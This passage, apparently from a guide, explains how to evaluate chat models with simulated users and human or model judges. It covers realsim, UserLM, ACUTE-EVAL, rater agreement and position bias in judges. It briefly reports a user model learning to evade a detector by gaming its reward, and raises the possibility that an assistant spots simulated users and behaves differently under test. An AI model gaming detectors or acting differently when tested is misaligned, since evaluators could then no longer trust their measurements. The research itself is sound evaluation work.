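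Liu and colleagues built a test called realsim from 1,000 real conversations in 16 domains, from cybersecurity to songwriting. It compares simulated users with real ones on eight dimensions: what they ask for, the feedback they give, their emotions, what they reveal about themselves, what they seem to know, the length of their messages, their vocabulary and readability, and their mistakes.

For categories such as feedback, realsim uses the total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the real and simulated shares and halves the total. If 80 per cent of real messages contained no feedback, 10 per cent positive and 10 per cent negative, and the simulated shares were 40, 60 and 0 per cent, the distance would be (40 + 50 + 10) ÷ 2 = 50 per cent, meaning that half of the simulated messages would have to change category to match the real ones.

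Liu and colleagues tested seven simulated users: UserLM, plus three ordinary models with two prompts each. The generic prompt described the user only as a human, while the specific one gave a persona suited to the scenario, such as "a newly diagnosed adult with type 2 diabetes".

| User | Words per conversation | Distance on feedback | Distance on personal details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 150 | – | – |
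| UserLM | 90 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, generic | 418 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, specific | 524 | 45.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 659 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, specific | 2,102 | 27.3 | 91.5 |
| Gemma 3, generic | 309 | 27.6 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 3, specific | 412 | 25.4 | 89.0 |

The ordinary models wrote more than real people, praised the assistant more often and said more about themselves. UserLM came closest to real people on most measures, but it had two advantages. Its training data came from WildChat, which also supplied some of the test conversations. The program also made it rewrite any message that wasn't between 3 and 25 words long, which partly explains why its messages were short.

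Some differences appear only within a domain. People applying for jobs mostly asked the assistant to write or edit something, whereas GPT-4o mini, playing the user, asked how to improve a résumé. People expressed sadness more often when writing songs and poems than when thinking up brand names, a difference UserLM didn't reproduce. An evaluator testing a careers assistant therefore needs to compare simulated users with real job applicants.

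Human judgments of realism can differ from statistical measures of it, as a recent experiment at the telecoms company Orange shows. For *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, researchers trained several small models on 87,677 real technical-support conversations and had each model write both sides of new ones. Sixteen employees then read conversations in pairs, some of them real, and chose the more realistic one without knowing the source of either. The researchers converted the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a larger gap between two ratings means the higher-rated side is more likely to win.

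Real conversations were rated 1111, and those from the best small model, a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, were rated 1103. GPT-4o mini, which was prompted but not specially trained, came last with 845. There were only 333 votes, and when the researchers repeatedly resampled them, the real conversations beat Qwen's 59 per cent of the time, which is close to a tie.

A program trained to tell real conversations from Qwen's was right 97.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It may have used patterns across thousands of conversations that no reader of a single pair could see, or quirks that don't matter. Since Qwen also wrote the support agent's lines, some of the clues may have come from those instead of the customer's. When the program classified single customer messages in the context of a real conversation, its accuracy for Qwen fell to 77.9 per cent.

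An assistant under test might pick up similar clues and treat a simulated user differently from a real one. The program's success shows only that the clues exist, because it was trained for this one task and an assistant in an ordinary conversation has no such training.

Comparing whole collections of conversations can also hide problems in individual ones, as Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*. A simulated user might sound natural but leave out most of the task in half of its conversations, then do the whole task but sound unnatural in the other half. Its averages could look respectable even though none of the conversations would be usable. They recommend testing both the collection and each conversation.

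### Why simulated users are easier to deal with

Assistant training can pull a model out of the user's role, and it also seems to affect how the model writes within that role. *Flipping the Dialogue* compared models trained to write users' messages. Some started from a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and others started from a version with assistant training. Those that started from the base model predicted real users' messages better.

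Typing also takes effort for a person but not for a model, so a person has a reason to stop at "daiki johnson 80273" if that gets the same result as a longer message. Gul and colleagues counted how many words users needed for each piece of information their task required. The median was 34 for real people and 83 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong general-purpose model.

A simulated customer also has no stake in the outcome, so it can cheerfully accept a poor answer, such as a refused refund. This might explain some of the missing anger, but it can't explain all the differences in the τ-bench study. The human participants were only playing customers and had no refund to lose either, yet they still wrote short messages and complained. People with their own money at risk might differ from simulated customers even more.

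The last likely cause is that the role prompt states the whole goal, so a model can simply copy it out. People seem less inclined to say everything at once, even when they have the whole goal. Participants in the τ-bench study also had a complete description of their task, but on a sample of 50 tasks they used 32 per cent of their words in their first two messages, compared with 43 per cent for GPT-5 mini. Shorter conversations raise this share by themselves, so it isn't a pure measure of how early users reveal information.

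### Asking for more realistic behaviour

If the prompt helps cause the problem, a better prompt might fix it. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write one for GPT-5 mini. They told the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask questions, push back, and show frustration after errors. They tested the prompt on the same 50 tasks.

| Measure | People | Usual prompt | New prompt |
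|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages containing a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages showing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages changing plan | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The instruction made the model less polite and led it to reveal less at the start, as intended. But it also doubled the model's uncertainty, which had already been about the same as people's. The model showed less emotion even though the prompt asked for frustration, and the index fell by more than six points.

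Some of that fall may be noise. Emotion appeared in about one message in 100, so in 50 conversations a few messages could change the rate a lot, and the Dice score exaggerates changes in rare behaviours. But the agent's success rates also moved further from those with people, which is harder to dismiss as noise. Zhou and colleagues conclude that improving one behaviour can make another worse, but not that prompting can never work.

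Adding a persona can also make a simulated user less realistic. In realsim, the specific persona raised GPT-5.2's distance from real users on personal details from 58.0 to 91.5 and more than tripled its word count. A model told that it is a newly diagnosed diabetic tends to mention the diagnosis, whereas many real people with diabetes would just ask about breakfast.

Changes to spelling and punctuation are easier to control and may make a transcript look more human, but they may not affect the results. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* used a program to alter capitalization, punctuation and occasional characters in simulated users' messages. The measured failure rate changed by −1.2 percentage points, with an interval from −4.2 to 1.4, so there is no clear sign that the edits make the test harder.

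### Training models to be users

The more ambitious remedy is to train a model on what real users write. UserLM, released with *Flipping the Dialogue*, was trained on about 344,000 WildChat conversations to produce the user's next message instead of the assistant's. It gets a short description of the user's goal without the details, because a model given all the details would mostly repeat them.

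Researchers tested how well UserLM predicted users' messages in a different collection. They measured this by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. UserLM's perplexity was 7.4, while that of an assistant model of the same size was 36.3. The vocabulary of UserLM's opening messages was also about as varied as real users', and much more varied than GPT-4o's.

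When UserLM replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user in coding and mathematics tasks, the GPT-4o assistant's score fell from 74.6 to 57.4 per cent. *Flipping the Dialogue* treats the lower figure as the more realistic estimate. That may be right, but a user who is harder to help isn't necessarily more realistic. In the τ-bench study, UserLM sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. In tests by Gul and colleagues, it conveyed only 64 per cent of the information its tasks required, while real users conveyed 96 per cent.

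Gul and colleagues trained its successor, UserLM-2.0, to stay on task as well as sound natural. They began with a model trained on real users' messages and had it talk to an assistant. They rewarded the user model for conveying the required information, ending the conversation at the right time, and evading a detector trained to distinguish its messages from real ones. They retrained the detector every 25 steps. In early experiments with a fixed detector, the model had learned to evade it within 75 steps by writing longer messages and taking fewer turns.

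They call a simulated conversation valid if it has no basic faults such as switching roles, ends properly, conveys at least 80 per cent of the required information, and is rated more likely real than not by at least one of three detectors.

| User | Information conveyed | Convinced a detector | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
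| SFTUser-14B | 60.7% | 40.9% | 14.1% |
| UserLM-8B | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |

UserLM-2.0 produces valid conversations more than three times as often as the best earlier simulator, SFTUser-14B. Real users conveyed 56 per cent of the required information in their first message, while two of the assistants prompted to play users conveyed 70 to 77 per cent. UserLM-2.0 was closer to the real users. About a third of its messages only repeated earlier information, which is almost exactly the human rate. One hundred valid conversations cost about 11 cents with UserLM-2.0, compared with $205 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

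Together with the votes at Orange, this is good evidence that simulated users are improving quickly. But UserLM-2.0 still does poorly on complicated tasks. Its conversations were valid 91 per cent of the time when a task had one required piece of information, but only 13 per cent of the time when it had seven. For real people the figures were 88 and 82 per cent.

The measure of validity also resembles the rewards used in training, so some of the gain may come from training the model to score well on that measure. Pangram, a commercial detector that was not used in the training, rated 59 per cent of UserLM-2.0's text as human, up from 51 per cent before the rewards. But a detector trained to recognise UserLM-2.0 gave its conversations an average 9 per cent chance of being real, while a similar detector built for the earlier version gave that version's conversations 25 per cent. The rewards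 seem to have made the model sound less like an AI assistant while giving its text other distinctive patterns.

UserLM-2.0 learned only from chatbot conversations that involved no software tools, and Gul and colleagues trained and tested it with only one assistant. An evaluator who needs simulated airline customers may have to train a model on real airline conversations, as Orange did for technical support. Few evaluators have such data, and a model trained on it may repeat customers' private information.

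### Choosing a model to play the user

Most evaluators will still prompt an existing model. *Flipping the Dialogue* argues against choosing the most capable one, reporting that better assistants make worse simulated users. The τ-bench study found no such simple rule. The index rose from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 to 73.5 for GPT-5.1, but fell from 74.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 61.7 for the much more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro. All these models are older than today's best. Among the newer models that Gul and colleagues prompted, GPT-5.6 Sol sounded the most natural, but it fooled a detector in only about one conversation in ten.

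Whether a more capable model simulates users better depends partly on what the evaluator measures. A capable model is more likely to remember a complicated goal, which helps in τ-bench, but it may also write longer and more polished messages. In realsim, GPT-5.2 was closer than GPT-4o mini to real people in its feedback and emotions, but further from them in word count.

Training probably matters more than capability for simulating users. The 8-billion-parameter UserLM predicted users' messages better than the 1-billion-parameter version, so a larger model can simulate users better when it is trained on data from users. At Orange, a half-billion-parameter model trained on the right data easily beat GPT-4o mini on realism.

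Since a model's capability is a poor guide to how realistically it plays a user, evaluators have to compare models directly. ImpactBench tested six models as the user in ten scenarios. Five experts, who didn't know which model was which, rated the realism of each conversation from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest average rating, 0.42 standard deviations above the mean, followed by Grok 4.3 at 0.04. Experts later read 86 conversations in which Claude Sonnet 5 played the user, and rated 81 per cent of them somewhat or very realistic.

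This is a sensible way to reject bad candidates, and the votes at Orange suggest that readers can spot an obviously artificial customer. But the experts read one conversation at a time and had no real ones for comparison, so their ratings can't show whether the simulated users as a group are too polite or too talkative. The experts also had to allow for the purpose of the test when judging realism, because ImpactBench's simulated users have instructions to push the assistant towards a failure. They judged that 71 per cent of the conversations put the assistant under significant or extreme pressure. Some real users push that hard, but the ratings don't show how many.

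## How far human judgements of the transcripts can be trusted

People often disagree about how well two models conversed, and the same person may judge the same conversation differently a few days later. People still seem the natural judges, because the aim is to find out how models will converse with people. Researchers also use human ratings to check judge models, so a fault in the ratings can pass into automatic scores.

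### The choices behind a rating

An evaluator with transcripts of two letting agents dealing with Priya, the simulated tenant with the broken boiler, could ask raters to mark each agent from 1 to 5, which dialogue researchers call a Likert rating. But one rater's 4 may be another's 3. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, also found that absolute ratings depended heavily on the day they were collected, perhaps because different crowdworkers were online. To compare their four models fairly, they had to collect all the ratings at the same time.

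Pairwise comparison reduces the effect of differences in how harshly people rate, because a harsh rater is harsh on both agents. But a win doesn't show whether the winner was any good. Raters also have to compare a new model with the old ones before it can be ranked.

Raters can judge every message or only the conversation as a whole. Judging every message shows where an agent went wrong, but a single overall rating is quicker and can reflect faults that build up gradually, such as opening every reply with the same apology.

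People who chat with a model can rate their own conversations, but when both speakers are models, every rater is a reader who has to imagine how a tenant like Priya would have felt.

The people who judge the transcripts can be crowdworkers or experts. Smith and colleagues cite earlier work in which experts agreed with one another more and separated models more clearly, but experts are harder to recruit. The two groups may also use the scale differently. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Ji, Graham and colleagues, 2022) describes an Amazon competition in which employees rated the chatbots 20 per cent lower on average than ordinary users did. The employees' and users' scores had a correlation of 0.93, so they probably ranked the chatbots in much the same order, though Amazon didn't publish how many judgements it used to calculate that figure.

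### Comparing whole conversations

In *ACUTE-EVAL*, a pairwise method from 2019, the evaluator first collects conversations for models A and B. For each comparison, a program picks one conversation from each model and shows the two side by side. The models' lines are in colour and their partners' lines are grey, because the rater has to judge only the models. The rater answers one question, such as which speaker sounds more human, by choosing A or B, with no option for a tie. The instructions strongly encourage a short written reason. The evaluator then counts the wins and applies a binomial test.

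Li and colleagues added several safeguards. They first had each crowdworker compare a conversation between two people with one involving a weak chatbot, where the right answer was known. They discarded the answers of anyone who preferred the chatbot or never gave a reason. Each crowdworker could do only a few comparisons, and no pair of conversations appeared twice. Li and colleagues also checked the method by putting the same model on both sides, and the votes split close to 50–50.

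They then tested 13 wordings of the question, four of them about interestingness. Raters compared a conversation between two people with one between a person and a weak, repetitive chatbot. Agreement was the share of raters who gave the more popular answer.

| Question | Agreement |
|---|---|
| If one speaker is interesting and one is boring, which is more interesting? (paraphrased) | 86.7% |
| "Which speaker is more interesting to talk to?" | 81.5% |
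| "Who would you rather talk to for fun?" | 70.8% |
| "Which speaker is more boring to talk to?" | 69.6% |

The question about boredom covers the same quality as the question at the top, but agreement on it was 17 percentage points lower. Some raters may have clicked on the speaker they liked without noticing that the boredom question was worded the other way round.

The evidence for any particular wording is weak. Each question got only about 20 answers, so the gap between the best and the worst is three or four people. For 17 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 64 to 95 per cent, which includes 70 per cent, the result for 14 out of 20. All four questions also used the same pair of conversations, which Li and colleagues had picked by hand. The test is a good reason to try several wordings before a large study, but a different wording might have done best with another pair of conversations.

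Agreement between raters does not show that their judgements measure conversational quality. Li and colleagues warn that raters can agree without understanding the question as the researcher intended. Raters would also agree almost perfectly on which speaker wrote more, but their answers would reveal very little about quality.

### Asking who is human

Raters in *Spot The Bot*, the round robin from 2020, label each speaker as human, bot or unsure instead of saying which one they prefer. Some of the conversations are between two people, so that raters can't assume every speaker is a bot. The chatbot with the better label wins, with "human" ranking highest, then "unsure", then "bot".

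The researchers expected every chatbot to give itself away eventually, so they also measured how long each one lasted. They cut most of the conversations after two, three and five exchanges, and gave each version to different raters. Then they used survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live after a treatment. They treated a rater labelling a chatbot as a bot as the equivalent of a patient's death.

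Each label gives only partial information about when a chatbot becomes recognisable as a bot. If a rater reads three exchanges and answers "human" or "unsure", the chatbot passed for at least three exchanges but might have failed on the fourth. If the rater answers "bot", the chatbot became recognisable somewhere in the first three. Survival analysis can use both kinds of label to estimate the chance that a chatbot is still passing after any given number of exchanges.

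Suppose 90 of 100 raters fail to spot a chatbot after two exchanges, 70 of another 100 fail after three, and 40 of another 100 fail after five. The chatbot's survival, meaning the share of raters who fail to spot it, falls from 0.9 to 0.7 to 0.4. A rival with scores of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 would be just as good at opening a conversation and much better at keeping it going. An average score would show that the rival was better, but not that it was better only in the later exchanges.

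Each judgement took about 25 seconds. In one of the three collections of conversations, 33 conversations per pair of chatbots were enough to produce the same ranking in 95 per cent of repeated samples. The other two collections needed more than 40. In one of these two, most of the instability in the ranking came from two chatbots of similar quality, and with either of them removed, 25 conversations per pair were enough.

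Asking judges whether a speaker seems human makes sense when both models play human characters, because the aim is to be believable. The question is less useful for an assistant. A model working as a letting agent might pass for a person if it made typing errors and acted offended, but it could still lose tenants. Five exchanges may also be too few for judges to recognise current models as machines, since they are far more fluent than the chatbots of 2020.

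### The same models under different methods

Smith and colleagues compared five methods on the same four models. One was the full version of BlenderBot, a chatbot from Facebook's research lab. The other three were BlenderBot without its minimum reply length, a much smaller version, and a version trained only on Reddit posts, not on conversations.

In one method, a person chatted with two models at once, picking one of their two replies after every message, and the conversation continued from that reply. In another, raters compared whole conversations, as in ACUTE-EVAL. Two methods used absolute ratings. People chatted with a single model, marked each reply as good or not, and scored the whole conversation from 1 to 5 at the end. The fifth method used self-chats. The table shows how often the full BlenderBot won when people were asked which model they preferred.

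| Opponent | Picking between replies | Comparing whole conversations | Marking each reply | Scoring the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum length | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Smaller version | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| Reddit only | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

People preferred the full BlenderBot to the Reddit version by 93 to 7 when they picked between replies, and by 70 to 30 when they compared whole conversations. Much of the difference between the two results comes from how Smith and colleagues counted. The 93 per cent is the share of conversations in which the full BlenderBot won more of replies two to six. It won 80 per cent of the individual choices across all six replies.

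Counting which model won each conversation, rather than each reply, enlarges any lead. The full BlenderBot won 82 per cent of the choices on replies two to six. If each choice were independent, a model with that win rate would win at least three of the five replies in about 96 per cent of conversations.

A real difference remains, at 80 per cent against 70. It is larger when the question is which speaker sounds more human, at 81 per cent of individual choices against 54 per cent of whole conversations. Smith and colleagues suggest that the Reddit version's replies often made little sense in context. Someone who has just asked a question notices this at once, but a person reading the transcript later may not. This is a concern for role-play between models, where all the raters only read the transcripts.

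The table can't show which method is most accurate. Smith and colleagues assumed that the full BlenderBot was the best model and looked for the method that gave it the clearest win, so a method that exaggerates differences would do well on this test.

Liu, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup*, had people chat with pairs of GPT-2 models and either pick the better reply (forced choice) or select every appropriate reply (free selection). They calculated that detecting a ten-point difference between two models takes 196 replies with forced choice and 667 with free selection. But they warn that forced choice can exaggerate the difference when both replies are good or both are bad. Suppose two letting agents both give acceptable replies 90 per cent of the time, but one is slightly warmer. Free selection would rate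 them equal, while forced choice might favour the warmer one in 70 per cent of cases.

### Long replies and last impressions

The row for the minimum reply length is the clearest evidence about length, since the two chatbots were otherwise identical. On three questions about preference, humanness and interestingness, people chose the version with longer replies 74 to 85 per cent of the time when they saw the two side by side. With absolute ratings, it won only 52 to 65 per cent of the time. Length is easy to see when two conversations are next to each other. People who picked the longer replies often explained their choice with words such as "detailed" and "information".

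This preference may be reasonable, since the minimum was only 20 tokens and a reply of that length may well make for better conversation than "Ok. Cool". But an evaluator who compares a model that writes long messages with one that writes short ones should report message lengths along with the win rate, so that readers can see whether length might explain the result.

The order of the messages also matters. Smith and colleagues found that people's marks for later replies predicted their final scores better than their marks for earlier ones. People may remember the end more clearly, or the later replies may have deserved more weight, because a chatbot can repeat itself only in later replies.

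Either explanation makes the ending of a role-play important. Raters may judge a transcript more harshly because the two models say goodbye six times than because an agent forgot to offer a discount halfway through. The evaluator can cut repeated farewells before showing transcripts to raters, as long as they apply the same rule to every model.

Judgements of first replies can mislead too. Judges comparing first replies chose the full BlenderBot over its smaller version only 26 per cent of the time, perhaps because it said "Hi" or "Hello" less often. By the second reply it was slightly ahead. Liu, Lange and colleagues dropped all first replies from their results because greetings vary little.

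### What agreement statistics show

Evaluators often report how frequently their raters agreed, but agreement can be high even when the ratings are worthless. Suppose two raters each call 90 per cent of Priya's messages natural, but choose which ones at random without reading them. They will both say "natural" for 81 per cent of messages (0.9 × 0.9) and "unnatural" for 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1), so they will agree on 82 per cent.

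Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here both the observed and the expected agreement are 0.82, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1. (Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, works on a similar principle and can handle more than two raters.)

Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. Suppose the two raters do read the messages, and agree on 90 out of 100. If each of them calls 90 messages natural, chance agreement is 82 per cent and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each calls only 50 messages natural, chance agreement is 50 per cent and kappa is 0.80. A low kappa can therefore mean that the raters were careless, or that one answer was much more common than the other.

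Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, got a very low one when they checked whether their simulated users sounded natural. They had 38 crowdworkers rate 421 messages, with three people rating each message. A majority called 82.1 per cent of the messages natural, and all three raters called a message unnatural in only 2.6 per cent of cases. Kappa was 0.057. (The 82.1 per cent is a share of messages and not a rate of agreement, so its closeness to the 82 per cent above is a coincidence.)

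The raters had very different standards. One called 11.9 per cent of messages natural, while at least one other called all of them natural. They agreed so little about individual messages that an evaluator couldn't use their ratings to find the bad ones and fix the prompts that produced them.

The overall average is more reliable. The raters' individual percentages had a standard deviation of 17.5 points, so the average over 38 people has a standard error of 17.5 ÷ √38, or about 2.8 points. Another 38 people from the same source would probably give a similar average. But to interpret it, an evaluator would also want to know what percentage of real users' messages the same people would call natural.

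Disagreement between raters can also be informative, because a chatbot that fools one of two raters has done better than one that fools neither. *Spot The Bot* uses two raters for each version of a conversation. When one rater labelled the weakest chatbot a bot, the other did too in 85 per cent of cases, compared with 38 per cent for Blender, the strongest.

The researchers compare these figures with 33 per cent, the agreement they would expect if raters chose among the three labels at random. That benchmark is too low for a label that raters use often. Raters who said "bot" at random nine times out of ten would agree on it far more often. The figures are good evidence that raters could tell strong chatbots from weak ones, but not that they agreed about particular conversations.

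### Asking the same person twice

Some disagreement between raters comes from people being unsure of their own judgements. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

When raters had originally said that one answer was much better, they chose the same side again in 34 of 46 comparisons (73.9 per cent). When they had said it was slightly better, they did so in 17 of 29 (58.6 per cent). Changing to "about the same" counted as not choosing the same side.

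Slight preferences are plausibly less stable, but the sample is too small to be sure. The Wilson intervals are 60 to 84 per cent for strong preferences and 41 to 74 per cent for slight ones. These intervals are probably too narrow, because all 75 judgements came from ten people. The participants also compared single answers, so the figures for whole conversations might be higher or lower.

Overall, people chose the same side 68 per cent of the time. We would expect this figure if everyone had a settled preference and each judgement matched it 80 per cent of the time. Two judgements would then agree when both matched the preference or both missed it, which would happen 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 per cent, of the time. Two people with identical tastes would also agree only 68 per cent of the time. Evaluators who want 90 per cent agreement on a close comparison may therefore expect more consistency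 than one person can manage.

One remedy is to ask people how strong each preference is and focus on the strong ones. The memory study did this to train and test a model that predicts people's choices, but it kept only 291 of 821 judgements. Doing the same with role-play would discard most of the data on models of similar quality, which are the hardest to rank.

### Readers and participants

Even a reader who rates transcripts consistently may not know how the person in the conversation felt. Bodigutla, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested this with Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, in *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*.

 

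Eight users tried to achieve 30 set goals. For half of the goals they rated their satisfaction with each response, and for the other half they rated the interaction so far. Outside annotators then rated the same exchanges.

| What people rated | Agreement among annotators | Correlation with users' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Each response | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| The interaction so far | 0.26 | 0.36 |

Annotators could tell fairly well whether a single response had satisfied the user, but not how the user felt about the whole interaction. There were only eight users, and most of the tasks were simple requests, such as asking Alexa to play a song. Success at these is easier to judge than whether a letting agent was fair about a discount.

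The annotators were also told to use the user's next message as evidence, for example if the user sounded frustrated or rephrased the request. Readers of role-play may lack this help, because simulated users rarely complain and often praise poor answers. A reader who relies on their reactions may overrate the assistant.

Agreement is weaker in open conversation. Liu, Lange and colleagues had a small group of experts judge 60 conversations that the participants had already rated. The researchers describe the agreement between the two groups, 0.44 to 0.51, as moderate.

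### Why averages can be stable when single ratings aren't

Problems like these have led some researchers to give up on human ratings. The organisers of ConvAI2, a chatbot competition, discarded their live evaluation after many conversations were senseless, offensive or contrary to the instructions. In response, Ji and colleagues developed a method of human rating that gave almost the same result when they ran it a second time.

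Each crowdworker has six conversations, five with ordinary chatbots and one with a chatbot that Ji and colleagues deliberately broke so that it gives random replies with some of the words swapped. After each conversation, the crowdworker rates their agreement with seven statements, such as that the chatbot was fun to talk to, on a slider from 0 to 100. If someone doesn't rate the broken chatbot significantly lower than the others, Ji and colleagues discard all of that person's ratings. They adjust the remaining scores for each person's average and spread, so that harsh and generous raters count equally.

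Ji and colleagues ran this evaluation twice on ten chatbots. In the first run 173 of 249 people passed the check, and in the second 139 of 248 did. The chatbots' overall scores in the two runs correlated at 0.969.

Individual ratings can be much less consistent than average ratings, because random errors cancel in an average. Suppose agent A deserves 65 out of 100 and agent B deserves 60, but single ratings scatter around these values with a standard deviation of 25. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a single rating of A is higher than a single rating of B only 56 per cent of the time. With 100 ratings of each, A's average is higher 92 per cent of the time, and with 400 it is higher 99.8 per cent of the time.

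Collecting more ratings doesn't remove errors that raters share. If A deserves 65 points and B deserves 60, but every rater adds eight points for long replies and only B writes them, B's average settles at 68 and A's at 65, however many ratings there are.

The correlation of 0.969 was easier to get because the ten chatbots ranged from good to very weak. When Ji and colleagues tested each pair of chatbots for a significant difference, the two runs led to the same conclusion for 82 per cent of pairs. The raters had also taken part in the conversations, so the result doesn't show that readers of transcripts would be as consistent.

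### Smaller questions

Another way to improve ratings is to ask about things that are easier to see. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) replaced overall scores with 16 yes-or-no labels for each message, such as whether the chatbot contradicted itself or ignored what the user had just said. Raters practised on three conversations with known answers, and only those who made few mistakes on the third could continue.

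Finch and colleagues tried this on 400 conversations between students and four chatbots, and had other raters use three of the usual methods. Raters agreed more about most labels than about most scores or comparisons, and the labels better predicted the students' own quality ratings. The table shows how many of the six possible pairs of chatbots each method could separate with 32 conversations per chatbot. The label result in each row is for the most sensitive label.

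| Quality | Yes-or-no label | Score per message | Score per conversation | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 5 (contradicts itself) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Emotional understanding | 5 (lacks empathy) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Knowledge | 6 (gets facts wrong) | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Some labels did worse, and the one for contradicting the user separated only one pair of chatbots. Comparisons did badly throughout, although Li and colleagues had found them more sensitive than scores. Li and colleagues' test was less controlled because they took their scores from earlier papers, but Finch and colleagues had only four chatbots and one group of raters.

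Labelling a conversation took about 15 minutes, while giving it a set of overall scores took under three. Finch and colleagues recommend overall scores for measuring overall quality, and labels for finding out what a chatbot is doing wrong.

### Preference and benefit

All these methods can measure more precisely what people like, but people may like a conversation that didn't help them. In the study by Finch and colleagues, the chatbots differed clearly in how often they got facts wrong, but their error rates were a poor predictor of the students' ratings. The students were making small talk and had no reason to check the facts. Someone asking about a medicine would have more at stake, but might be no better at spotting an error.

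Customers can also be wrong about whether they got what they came for, as the disagreements between people and τ-bench's fixed rule suggest. Suppose one letting agent sympathises with Priya and books an engineer for Friday, while another curtly books one for Wednesday at 4 pm. A reader who doesn't know which appointments were free might well prefer the sympathetic agent, although it leaves a toddler without heating for two more days. The evaluator can avoid this by checking the booking separately, or by showing raters which appointments each agent could have offered.

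Conversations without a single right outcome need another measure of benefit. Zheng and colleagues write checklists of the information a user needs, averaging 18 items, and count how many items the model supplies. An answer gets no credit for being long or friendly. But a checklist can miss things that matter to people, such as whether an explanation was easy to follow, so it complements their ratings and can't replace them.

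What counts as good also depends on who the raters are. Amazon's employees gave harsher ratings than its customers, and the crowdworkers who judged naturalness ranged from accepting almost nothing to accepting everything. If tenants over 70 and tenants in their twenties want different things from a letting agent, an average of their ratings may not reflect either group's view, so the evaluator should report the two groups separately.

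## Language models and fixed rules as judges

Once models hold the conversations, the main work left is reading and rating the transcripts, so most evaluators automate that too. Three methods are common. A judge model, separate from the two speakers, can score the transcript against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. The simulated user can rate the conversation it just had. Or a program can apply a fixed rule to the outcome, as τ-bench does with its database.

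Suppose an evaluator wants to score an agent that has dealt with Priya, the simulated tenant with the broken boiler. A fixed rule could check that the appointments book shows her flat on Wednesday at 4 pm and that the discount is no more than £40. It would give the same score every time, however charming the agent was. But it would give full marks to an agent that booked the right appointment and was rude throughout. τ-bench's scores often differed from customers' own views.

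A rule also needs a record to check. Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) built 2,500 scenarios in which a customer complains to a company for *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* No database shows whether such a complaint ended well, so a model reads each transcript and records whether the customer accepted the offer, whether they gave up, and how much money the agent offered as goodwill. Any mistake the model makes in reading the transcript can therefore make the recorded outcome wrong.

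The simulated user has information that the agent lacks, such as the fact that Priya would have settled for £30, and getting its rating takes almost no extra computation. But simulated users rate conversations far more generously than people do. A separate judge model that took no part in the conversation can assess tone or coherence, though it has its own biases.

### A judge call, step by step

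A judge call is a single request to the judge model. It contains one transcript, or two for a pairwise comparison, along with the criteria and instructions for the answer. To compare two agents that both dealt with Priya, an evaluator might write:

> Here are two conversations between a tenant and a letting agent, followed by the appointments and discounts the agents could offer. For each agent, say whether it asked for the facts it needed, whether it offered an appointment the tenant could keep, and whether it was polite. Then say which agent did better. Don't let the length or order of the conversations affect your answer. End with A, B or TIE.

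The list of appointments is there because a judge without it couldn't tell that an agent had offered Friday when Wednesday was free.

One published judge prompt, in *PReMISE* (2026), lists the criteria, tells the judge not to let the order of the replies influence it, and allows only A or B as the answer. Another, in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), requires the judge to pass or fail each candidate on every criterion and to decide which candidate is better on it. Both prompts compare single replies, but the same layout works for conversations. Giving a separate verdict on each criterion makes the output longer, but it lets the evaluator see why an agent lost.

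Telling a judge to ignore the order of two conversations doesn't guarantee that it will. The program can call the judge twice, swap the conversations the second time, and average the results. Suppose agent A wins 80 of 100 comparisons when its conversation comes first and 50 of 100 when it comes second. Its average win rate is 65 per cent, and the order moves the result by 15 points in each direction. If a judge always picked the first conversation, A would win all 100 comparisons when it came first and none when it came second. The average would be 50 per cent, which is right for a judge that can't tell the agents apart.

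Swapping is impractical when a judge ranks many conversations at once. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had each judge rank eight models' conversations with the same simulated patient. Eight conversations can appear in 40,320 orders, so they shuffled the order for every call, estimated how much each position raised or lowered a conversation's rank, and subtracted that amount.

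### SOTOPIA's seven scores

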